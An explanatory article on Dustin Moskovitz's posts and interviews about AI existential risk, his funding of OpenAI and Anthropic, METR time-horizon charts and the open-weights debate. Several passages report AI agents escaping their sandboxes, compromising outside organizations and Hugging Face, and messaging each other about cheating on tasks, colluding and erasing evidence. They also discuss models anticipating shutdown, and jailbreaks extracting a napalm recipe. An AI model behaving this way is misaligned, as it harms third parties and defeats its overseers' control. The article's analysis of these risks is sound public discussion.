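# Dustin Moskovitz's public statements on AI existential risk on X, Threads and Bluesky

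## Who Moskovitz is and where he posts

Dustin Moskovitz (born 1984) is an American entrepreneur and philanthropist. In 2004 he co-founded Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg, his roommate at Harvard, and became its first chief technology officer. He left in 2008 to start Asana, which sells software for managing projects and tasks, and was its chief executive for 13 years before becoming chair in mid-2025. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give their money away through their foundation, Good Ventures, and are among the largest funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm.

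He also argues about AI in public, mostly in short posts on X (formerly Twitter), Threads and Bluesky. Much of the argument concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and some concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. He also comments on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall these models after release, so people disagree about whether powerful ones should be released at all.

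Moskovitz funds much of the outside scrutiny of AI labs, and he also helped fund two of the labs.

### The funder

Until 2025, Moskovitz did his AI work while running Asana. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025, he said he gave up running the company partly because he is an introvert who never wanted to manage people and found the job exhausting. His philanthropy had also grown bigger and more urgent. He called himself "pretty much a short timelines person", meaning that he thinks extremely powerful AI could be close. He said he kept disagreeing with staff at his own grantmaker but never had time to pursue his side of the argument. By that autumn he was building prototypes with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and spending far more time on what other people were saying about AI. He made his earlier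 remarks about AI while running a company, which may explain any old posts that look careless.

The grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the couple's total giving at more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in 2025. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* and the technology news site TNW give a higher figure of about $7 billion, which counts everything Coefficient has directed, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna.

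AI receives a smaller share of this funding than his reputation suggests. The largest grants on Coacci's list went to health charities: the Malaria Consortium received at least $300 million, Evidence Action $200 million and Helen Keller International $100 million. In a January 2023 post, Moskovitz wrote that the funding was "still mostly focused on global health". The post survives in upcarta's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a profile page on a site that collects people's recommendations. He can still dominate AI safety funding because the field is small.

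Some of the AI money has gone into policy. He told Stratechery that "we" had been involved in the restrictions on chip exports, and conceded that people could legitimately disagree with him about this. He said most of the rest of the policy effort had got nowhere. When people complained about a patchwork of AI regulations, he asked whether there could be one first.

By his own account, Moskovitz has less control over Open Philanthropy than outsiders assume. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, he wrote that he had one non-controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board. He said his apparent power came from the shortage of other donors, and that he would happily leave the board. In the same set of comments, which date from 2024 or earlier, he insisted on "agency over our grants" and said he was tired of discovering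 that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. These claims are compatible, because a donor who supplies most of the money doesn't need a controlling vote to stop something. He also reminded his critics that the staff were not a "homogenous blob of opinions" and that many of them disagreed with him, so his posts are poor evidence of Coefficient Giving's views, and its publications are poor evidence of his.

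### OpenAI and Anthropic

Moskovitz told Stratechery that he had been investing in AI since 2012, when he backed a start-up called Vicarious. His Twitter biography listed Vicarious alongside Asana and Good Ventures.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit barely more than a year old, paid as $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could decide how to spend it, and it came with a board seat. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Good Ventures lists the same terms on its website. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Because the money was a donation, it gave Open Philanthropy influence for a few years but no shares in OpenAI.

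Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, part of which Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The excerpt gives no date for the break and describes no particular quarrel. By April 2024 Moskovitz had written on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is very hard to remove someone from power without a smoking gun, "as we've recently observed with sama", and as one continuously observes with Elon Musk. "Sama" is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom the board had fired in November 2023 and taken back within days. The remark, an aside in a discussion of how to prevent scandals, shows little warmth toward Altman but doesn't explain the falling-out.

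Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leadership took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with the technology. Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, also in 2021. He had a personal connection to the company through Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and later went to work there.

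Moskovitz also became a board observer, someone who attends board meetings without a vote. In October 2025 he told Stratechery "I'm a board observer at Anthropic", but thirteen months later the Times described the role as past. He probably left the role in between, though neither account gives a date. In the Stratechery interview he spoke frankly about the discomfort of his position. He said that anyone who funds a lab may be funding dangerous capabilities, and that even pure safety research, such as studying how a model works inside, can carry that risk. He did not feel he had resolved the matter.

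By the time of that interview he and Tuna no longer owned the shares. In early 2025 they transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it on the public market, a spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. Coacci described it as a vehicle that would reinvest the returns, and valued the stake at $500 million. (That is a valuation of the shares he moved, and shouldn't be read as the sum he first put in. It also has no connection with the $500 million that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic, a stake that fetched $884 million after FTX collapsed.)

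The shares have since become worth much more. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $80 billion, and by Nolan's figures it ended its first day of trading with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, before falling back toward $1 trillion. Two months earlier, Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, had put the Moskovitz stake at more than $7.7 billion and named Good Ventures as its holder, to argue that Anthropic's money biases the safety groups Moskovitz funds. The size is plausible, since the Times also reported a stake worth billions, but the holder's identity remains unconfirmed. If Levine's account is right, Moskovitz gets no richer when Anthropic's shares rise, but whether he has a say in how the gains are spent depends on which nonprofit holds the shares.

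In the week of the offering, the couple distanced themselves somewhat from the company by telling the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

Moskovitz told Stratechery that Asana's customers include leading AI labs, a tie that gets less attention than his others. He held about half of Asana's shares when he stepped down as chief executive. He has no obvious commercial reason to annoy those labs in public, which doesn't show that his criticism is sincere but counts against the idea that he criticizes to help his business.

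### X, then Threads and Bluesky

His account on X was @moskov, and he used it for serious announcements long before he was known for his views on AI. In September 2016, he announced on Twitter and in a Medium essay that he and Tuna would spend $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump (Fortune, 2016).

The posts that upcarta preserves run from January 2022 to 17 February 2023. In the last one, he praises Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, for ordering staff back to the office. He could have kept posting for months afterward without those posts appearing in the profile, which includes only posts in which he recommended something, such as a book or an article.

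On Threads, Meta's rival to X, he is also @moskov. He started posting there sometime between July 2023, when Threads opened, and June 2024, by which time his Threads posts were appearing on Techmeme, a site that gathers technology headlines and reactions to them. It is unclear whether he stopped using X when he joined Threads, since many people used both for a while.

On Bluesky, Moskovitz posts as @moskov.goodventures.org. Bluesky lets users take a web domain as their handle only if they prove that they control it. Whoever set up this account therefore had access to Good Ventures' own site, which makes an impostor very unlikely. The handle doesn't show when he joined, and the date of his first post there is uncertain.

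Moskovitz has made no known statement about when or why he left X. One guess is that he left because of Musk, whom he plainly dislikes, judging by the forum comment about people who are hard to remove from power. Musk bought the company in October 2022, but Moskovitz was still posting there in January and February 2023, so the purchase alone did not make him leave, at least not immediately.

He kept posting after the move. The November 2026 Times article mentioned multiple social media posts in which he worried that Anthropic, and AI generally, was advancing too fast for society to control. His tone changed over these years, most visibly in his quarrels with critics.

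### How far to trust the record

Many of his posts are now easiest to find, or only available, on sites that copied them. The copies are mostly good evidence of what he wrote and roughly when. They are much weaker evidence of what he meant, because a social media post is often part of a conversation that the copy may leave out.

An April 2022 entry on Upcarta reads, in full, "That's my favorite book". The site identifies the book as David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* but doesn't show whom Moskovitz was answering. The missing context is harmless here, but it matters for a one-line reply about existential risk, where the same words could be agreement, sarcasm or a correction of somebody else's numbers.

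Texxr, an aggregator that carries many of Moskovitz's posts, puts the label "View on X" on posts he made on Bluesky. A reader who trusted the label would think he was still active on X long after he had moved. Texxr also runs the text he is quoting together with his reply. This is the more serious error, because he often quotes people to disagree with them, and a careless reader could attribute their opinions to him.

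Techmeme collects posts that react to the day's technology news, and upcarta collects recommendations. Neither is meant to be a representative sample of what Moskovitz says. The number of surviving posts on a subject therefore shows very little about how much he cares about it, and a gap of several months may mean only that nobody was copying his posts.

His forum comments are longer and under his own name, but the profile page that collects them omits their dates and the comments he was answering. The Stratechery interview is a better source because it has a recording date, includes the questions, and gave him room to qualify his answers. Its transcript has him claiming to be "a chair" at Open Philanthropy, although Tuna is the chair and he is a board member. He probably misspoke or the transcriber misheard. The wording of his statement to the Times is certain, but he has a spokesman, and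 the statement was prepared and issued on the day Anthropic went public, so it is a poor guide to how he talks when someone on the internet has irritated him, which only his posts show.

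## How serious he thinks the danger is, and why alignment matters

In a June 2023 interview with CNBC, Moskovitz was enthusiastic about AI and worried about its risks. A month later, in *AI can make work more human*, Moskovitz (2023) promised readers better-planned days and eventually a future that is "unimaginably good", and mentioned in passing that his worries about AI went well beyond its effect on work. The essay ran on the website of Asana, which was building AI into its product, so his optimism, unlike his worry, was good for business. In August he told the podcast host Tim Ferriss that he woke up every day amazed by what he could do with AI, and added, "And also I hope it doesn't kill us."

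He compared AI safety to driving. You expect to reach your destination, but you still wear a seat belt and follow the rules of the road, and the state licenses drivers. The comparison makes his position sound milder than it is, because people worked out road safety over decades of crashes, and he fears we may not have that long to work out AI safety.

The fullest versions of his argument are in the Ferriss conversation and in the last part of the Stratechery interview of October 2025. Put together, they go like this:

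1. AI will become extremely capable, possibly soon.
2. The people who build it may not be able to control it.
3. Competition leaves them too little time to learn how.
4. So the labs should slow down.

He didn't number the steps himself, and his version of the last one became a good deal stronger in 2026.

### Why control might fail

Moskovitz told Stratechery that today's systems "are on the path and we will get there", referring to artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people. He thought this would take more than a bigger model, and that much would depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act. He expected the result to be an overwhelming force that nobody could opt out of, and he wasn't sure capitalism would still exist afterward.

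Alignment matters because a system this powerful would act on whatever goals it actually had. He told Ferriss that alignment is difficult because developers have to tell the system what people want, and people can't agree on that. Philosophers still argue about fairness, and most human values involve trade-offs that nobody has written down. He also said that AI systems naturally try to achieve a goal as fully as possible, which is a bad fit for values that have to be balanced against each other.

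The next part of his argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system is trying to maximize, it will do better with more resources and control, and it will fail if somebody, most likely a human, switches it off. A powerful enough system might therefore decide to contain humans as a step toward some other goal, perhaps one they gave it. Moskovitz added that none of this requires the system to be conscious.

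His argument depends heavily on the word "maximize". A chatbot that has learned to imitate human writing isn't obviously maximizing anything in the world, and he gave Ferriss no evidence that such systems pursue goals so single-mindedly. He did give evidence that chatbots are hard to control. Developers could not reliably stop them from threatening users, or from giving a napalm recipe to someone who coaxed them in the right way. He argued that if the labs can't enforce simple rules on weak systems, they have little reason to expect success with subtle rules on strong ones. This is a good reason to think that control may fail, but it doesn't show that a model would then act against people.

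Some of the danger he described comes from AI that does what its user wants, so the developer has to restrain the user as well as the model. He began his answer to Ferriss with engineered pathogens, because more people agree about them. Somebody trying to make a bioweapon today tends to get stuck, and a language model could help them past each obstacle. In 2023 he thought the models helped only a little, but that this could change within one to three generations. People often ask him whether there is a scarce ingredient, like uranium, that governments could regulate. He said biology has none, and that 3D-printed guns are a closer comparison than nuclear weapons. He proposed conventional remedies: close the loopholes that let people talk a model out of its refusals, monitor customers and cut off suspicious ones, and test widely for new diseases to catch outbreaks early.

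### Why time might run out

Moskovitz does not think alignment is impossible. The physicist David Deutsch, whose book Moskovitz once called his favorite, wants no constraints on AI at all. Moskovitz told Ferriss that he basically agreed with Deutsch that ordinary trial and error could solve these problems. He disagrees with Deutsch about speed, because hard problems usually take many decades to solve and extremely powerful AI might arrive in ten years or, at the fast end, within one.

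AI labs could in principle gain time by being careful, but Moskovitz argues that competition discourages it. He told Ferriss that when people explain how alignment will get solved, they picture an ideal lab that keeps its untested AI in a safe box, away from the internet and critical infrastructure. His response was "Yeah, I believe you," but at least ten other actors are building AI too. Safety work takes money and time, and a lab that does it may not have the most powerful model on the market, so every lab has a reason to do less of it than it would like. By 2025 he was calling this Moloch, the AI safety community's name for competition that pushes everyone toward a result none of them wants.

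In the Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson brought up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019. He suggested that the caution looked quaint by 2025 and might have made later warnings harder to believe. Moskovitz answered that no researcher had thought GPT-2 could take over anything. He said they thought releasing it would accelerate the race, and "it was the starting gun". His point about takeover is fair, but it leaves out OpenAI's main public reason at the time. That was misuse, such as machine-written fake news, so people who remember the warning as overblown have some basis for it.

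The race is an awkward subject for Moskovitz because he helped fund OpenAI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without Open Philanthropy's grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the money, it would most likely have had to raise its next round and create its for-profit arm sooner, so the grant may even have slowed things down, though he called this a hope. He based it on rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Holden Karnofsky, who had taken the seat on OpenAI's board. Nobody can check what OpenAI would have done without the grant, and both men have an obvious reason to prefer this answer.

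### No stated probability

Many people in AI safety state a p(doom), their probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers gave figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. No such figure from Moskovitz has turned up.

When Ferriss asked Moskovitz how he assigned probabilities to the risks, he described the risks but gave no probabilities. The closest he came was to compare his view with that of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he placed at the most worried end of the debate. Moskovitz called the risks very serious but not "quite as likely to occur" as Yudkowsky thinks, and said he had more faith in humanity's resilience. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain unless the world changes course, so Moskovitz's own estimate could be almost any lower number.

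Two years later Thompson asked whether one AI would win outright or several would coexist. Moskovitz said several would, "if we survive". He clearly considers not surviving a real possibility, but the phrase is as consistent with a 5% risk as with a 50% one. In the same interview he said he expected "something pretty bad" to happen with AI. He meant an accident that would frighten customers and regulators and have a chilling effect on the industry. Since people would survive such an accident, the remark isn't a forecast of extinction.

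In a forum comment from around 2023, Moskovitz wrote that he and his colleagues were underfunding existential risk "even without longtermism math". Longtermists give great weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, so even a tiny chance of extinction can justify huge spending. Moskovitz was saying that the danger to people alive now, or soon to be, was enough on its own to justify spending more.

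### "AI Safety Week"

In a Bluesky post of about 10 September 2026 on what he called "AI Safety Week", Moskovitz put three pieces of news side by side: a researcher's resignation, AI agents getting outside their sandboxes, and Anthropic's coming "$2T IPO". (A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where developers can test a system without letting it touch anything real.)

The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reported that the post had 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan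 for aligning superintelligence. The agents included Anthropic's own models, which Newton reported had broken out of their sandboxes and compromised at least three outside organizations. That Wednesday, Anthropic said it had hired METR, a research group that tests AI models, to investigate. On the share sale, Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that Anthropic was pursuing a $2 trillion valuation amid calls for a pause in AI development, while Sam Altman considered a listing of OpenAI "ill-advised".

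The agent incidents are the strongest evidence of the three. In the old story about the ideal lab, the safe box was supposed to work, but here it had failed at a company that takes safety more seriously than most. The incidents don't show that the models were seeking power or trying to avoid being shut down, the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Coxon's resignation is testimony from someone who had seen the work up close, and Hubinger's reply makes it harder to dismiss as a grudge. The share sale is relevant to whether a company with public shareholders will find it easier or harder to slow down, but not to whether AI is dangerous. Moskovitz had been worried about that kind of shareholder pressure since at least 2023.

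### Rebuttal and disbelief

Around 18 September, he distinguished on Bluesky between "rebuttal" and "disbelief". Someone rebuts an argument by denying one of its premises and giving a reason, whereas someone who merely disbelieves it rejects the conclusion without disputing the premises, usually because the conclusion sounds absurd.

Moskovitz told Stratechery that he didn't believe the worries about AI when people in the effective altruism community first brought them to him in the early 2010s. He thought, "That's sci-fi, it's not going to turn out like this". But calling something science fiction doesn't identify a mistake in the argument for it, and plenty of science fiction has come true.

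He also told himself that developers would build powerful AI on machines cut off from the internet, and turn it off if there was a problem. This is still one of the most common reasons people give for not worrying, and it is a real rebuttal because it explains how developers would keep control. It relies on a prediction about how developers will behave, and when Moskovitz checked that prediction, he decided his old view was "so dumb". Connecting the AI to the internet was the very first thing developers did. The most impressive demos had the fewest controls, because the easiest way to make a demo is to leave out the permissions. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, but then somebody made ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy the world.

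These observations refute the claim that developers will keep AI confined. They are weaker evidence against the claim that someone could still shut it down. ChaosGPT destroyed nothing, and a company can shut down its own servers even if they are online. To answer the second claim, he needs the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that a capable enough system would anticipate a shutdown and act first, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere. The sandbox escapes make this easier to imagine, but no AI has yet made it impossible for its developers to shut it down permanently.

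A sceptic can fairly object that disbelief isn't always lazy. Whoever predicts an unprecedented catastrophe has the burden of proof, and people have made clever arguments for the end of the world many times before. You can be confident that one of these arguments contains a mistake without being able to find it. Long arguments are also weaker than they feel. If catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and you give each a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is under 1%.

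But if each step is 70% likely, the combined probability is 24%, so the sceptic has to rebut the argument by explaining which steps are unlikely and why. The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Yudkowsky says disaster is coming, so he needs a great deal of evidence. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he thought it worth acting because his timelines included short ones, "but I don't know what's going to happen". He only has to show that the danger is plausible enough to justify the precaution. That is easy when the precaution is a research grant, but much harder when he is asking the most valuable companies in the world to slow down. Without a probability from him, it is hard to tell whether he has justified that request.

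### The call to slow down

In 2023 Moskovitz told Tim Ferriss that he felt "pretty good" about OpenAI and Anthropic. He knew their leaders, including Sam Altman, and thought they cared about safety as if their own lives and their families' lives depended on it. He saw this as the world's main advantage, and thought the best available plan was to get more people at more labs to care as much. But he warned that the AI race might overpower good intentions.

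In October 2025 he told Stratechery that going slowly, or at any rate less quickly than at present, was "the better way to go fast". His reasons were partly commercial, since a bad accident would hurt both the labs and Asana. He distanced himself from people who wanted a full pause, calling them one subgroup of effective altruists and noting that he hadn't signed their letter.

In November 2026, on the day Anthropic went public, he and Cari Tuna told the New York Times that the company and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". Those words contain no business argument, and they apply to the same people whose good character had reassured him three years earlier. Others asked for more that day. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build even more powerful AI.

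Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it disputes that the danger calls for slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the company dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. Moskovitz makes the same point about the ten other actors, but Kaplan offers it as a reason to keep going.

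Anthropic has a more hopeful version, which it calls the "race to the top". After the share sale, a spokesperson repeated to Nolan that Anthropic shows a lab can be careful and still succeed commercially, which leads labs to compete on safety. The spokesperson was defending the company in general, not answering Moskovitz. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the case at more length a month earlier, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said the strategy works only for a company at the frontier, and listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this delay had probably used up much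 of a several-month lead.

That was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic delayed a release, and Moskovitz is asking for slower development. A lab can hold a model back from customers for four months while it builds the next one. The race to the top also depends on rivals following. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay gave defenders a head start but didn't stop a competitor from building much the same capability.

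Moskovitz and Tuna are closer to Anthropic on a joint slowdown. In a blog post that Gizmodo covered, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It admitted that nobody yet has a system for checking, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Moskovitz and Tuna addressed Anthropic's rivals too, so they may want much the same thing. In the part of their statement that the Times quoted, they don't make clear whether Anthropic should slow down before the others agree to.

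## What he says about AI progress, timelines and open-weight models

Moskovitz used to think AI would improve slowly. He told Stratechery that in the days of GPT-2 he said language models couldn't do math, would never scale and were "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that only recombine text they have seen. He later checked these statements as predictions and found that they had failed. Since 2025 he has posted about other people's predictions in much the same way.

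### Half a point of productivity

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". According to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they compared AI to electricity, the car and the internet. They expected it to change the economy over decades, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

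Moskovitz answered it that month in an eight-post thread. He started from an estimate that chatbots and coding tools had raised American labor productivity by about half a percentage point. He thought this was already large and could reach 2.5% with more hours of use.

The gain for the whole economy is the share of working hours in which people use AI, multiplied by how much more they get done in those hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had quoted an estimate that in August 2024 Americans used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours, and that this raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 of a point. The midpoints are 2% of hours and half a point, so Moskovitz's figure probably comes from there. Both ends of the range imply the same gain for each hour of use, 25%:

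- 2% of hours × 25% = 0.5%
- 10% of hours × 25% = 2.5%

Getting to 2.5% therefore takes five times as much use. In a 40-hour week, that means going from 48 minutes to four hours.

This assumes that every hour with a chatbot is equally useful. The fourth is probably less useful than the first, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most. Someone who finishes early also may not use the spare time to produce more. But the models keep improving, and if the gain per hour doubled to 50%, two hours a week would be enough.

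Even if Moskovitz is right, 2.5% is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not a lasting increase in its growth rate. American productivity usually grows by about 1.5% to 2% a year, so he was describing slightly more than a normal year's growth. Economists would welcome that gain, but it is compatible with AI being like electricity. The thread is a good argument that the tools are useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor never said they weren't.

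His own experience selling software gives them some support. Six months later he told Stratechery that companies buy chat licenses for their whole staff and then find many employees don't use them. He expected most AI use over the next two years to come from automated workflows that no employee has to start. At Asana, for example, sorting customer feedback used to take hundreds of hours, and AI now does it as each item arrives. If he is right, hours of human use will be a poor measure of how much work AI does, and his 2.5% could turn out much too low.

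### METR's chart

In December 2025 Moskovitz shared a more direct measure of progress, a METR chart that gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. This means METR expected the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a human expert that long. The figure refers to the human's working time, not the model's.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then gives the tasks to the model and fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives

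P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a more than elevenfold range, or about three and a half doublings. METR's long-run trend at the time was a doubling about every seven months, so the interval covers roughly two years of progress. That is too wide to tell whether the model could manage a couple of hours' work or half a working week, but still precise enough to show that models had improved a lot in 2025, because METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at only about 50 minutes.

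The range is wide partly because METR had few long tasks. The results were also erratic. Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. The logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it fits these results badly. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. At an 80% success rate, METR's estimated horizon for the same model was only 27 minutes.

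That October, Moskovitz had told Stratechery that Claude Code could go for "two hours of human time" before it got stuck and needed him. This was one person's rough impression of an earlier model rather than a benchmark result, but it is close to what METR was measuring for leading models that year.

METR revised its test a month after he shared the chart, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the new results as showing that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the type of training behind the speed-up, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5.

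The trend Moskovitz pointed to was real and got steeper, but the exact numbers have become harder to interpret. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledged that even its revised test had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and said it was working on harder ones. If a model passes nearly every task, the test can't easily show whether its horizon is two days or two weeks. METR also warns that it may measure new models late or not at all, so its highest published figure may be well below the horizon of the best model in use.

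### A three-year forecast, and no date

In January 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about AI, predicted that within three years someone would build a new web browser mostly with AI-written code. Within days, Moskovitz said this seemed to be coming true. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had just described how a large group of AI agents had written more than a million lines of code for a browser in about a week.

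A browser is a serious test because it is a huge program whose parts all have to work together, and a person would need far longer than five hours to write one. But Cursor's browser was a demonstration that displayed web pages with visible faults, and programmers pointed out that it relied on existing open-source components. Browsers also have detailed public specifications and ready-made tests, so agents can check their own work, which they can't do in most jobs. Willison's forecast of three years was clearly too long for a rough working version. But people like to post about predictions that come true early and rarely mention those that come true on schedule, so this example doesn't show that AI forecasts are generally too slow.

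Moskovitz has given no known date for human-level AI. In 2023 he told Ferriss that extremely powerful AI might be ten years away, or one year at the fast end. In October 2025 he told Stratechery that he had short timelines, but he didn't say how short. His most precise forecast in that interview was about slide decks, which he thought humans wouldn't be making at all two years later.

He was more definite about who would have powerful AI. He didn't think any lab had much of a technical advantage that competitors couldn't copy. The one exception he could imagine was a lab such as Anthropic keeping its next coding agent for itself and using it to build something. That is close to recursive self-improvement, which he argued about in June 2026.

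### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

If no lab can stay far ahead, an open-weight model will probably soon be able to do whatever the best closed model can do. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the delay at about six months.

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz's old roommate, made the best-known argument for open-source AI in an essay published alongside Llama 3.1, Meta's new family of open-weight models. He posted the essay on Threads as pictures of text, according to the blog post *Llama 3.1* (2024). He wrote that building services within the limits Apple sets on its platforms was one of his formative experiences, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor again. Gruber (2024), who writes about Apple, asked which innovations Apple had blocked and why Meta hadn't released them on Android.

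Gruber's question is fair, but the worry about dependence is reasonable even if Zuckerberg exaggerated his grievance. A hospital that builds its systems on one company's model can lose access or face a higher price, and downloading the weights protects it from both. In July 2026 a group of large technology companies made a related argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, pointing out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that the American military uses it.

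Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer. LWN (2024), a news site about free software, quotes him as saying that open source would spread the technology more safely and stop a few companies from concentrating power. His example was Linux, an open-source operating system whose code thousands of outsiders can check for mistakes. He thought that if criminals used open models, large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to defend against them. He added that China would probably steal closed models anyway.

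In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the comparison with Linux fails. An insecure copy of Linux mostly harms the person using it, who therefore wants to fix it, but someone running an AI model may want it to be unsafe, and the harm falls on other people. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported that his group could strip the safety training from a smaller Llama 3 model in minutes for $0.50. The researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, whereas a public release gives it to everyone.

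Mowshowitz did not think Llama 3.1 itself was dangerous, and on balance he was glad to have it. He worried that Meta would keep releasing stronger models until one of them was dangerous, and that by then nobody could take it back.

No reply from Moskovitz to Zuckerberg's essay has turned up, although both men were using Threads that summer. His earlier proposals suggest he would lean toward Mowshowitz's view. In 2023 he wanted AI companies to monitor their customers and cut off suspicious ones. As TIME explained in its report on Llama, companies can do this when they sell access through their own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights. He also told Stratechery that better scaffolds would turn what now look like weaker models into more powerful ones. If so, a model could pass every safety test at release and become dangerous later. He didn't apply this to open weights in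 the interview, but it is a strong argument for caution about them.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, raised the same question. Moskovitz was posting on Threads that June, during the debate over the bill, but no text of any comment he made on it has been found either. Semafor reported that month that one of the bill's chief backers, Dan Hendrycks, ran the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Moskovitz, though that funding doesn't mean he supported every clause of the bill.

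The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, and supporters of open source objected that nobody can do this with a model they have given away. In June 2024 its sponsor amended it to cover only copies under the developer's control. According to Mowshowitz, the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶, though its successor would presumably have crossed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

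### "Kimi-thena"

Around 31 August 2026, Moskovitz posted a joke that seems to be about the shutdown problem. That summer, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read analysis of the incident in August. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, discussing how to cheat on their tasks, work together and erase the evidence.

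Moskovitz's post mentioned a "Kimi-thena". Kimi is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the rest of the name looks like Athena. He probably meant that OpenAI's agents were at least running on OpenAI's servers. An agent can do damage all over the internet, but it needs the model for every step, so OpenAI can stop it by stopping the model. If the next rogue agent runs on Kimi, Moonshot can't do the same, because the weights may be on anybody's machine. This is an interpretation of a joke that Moskovitz didn't explain.

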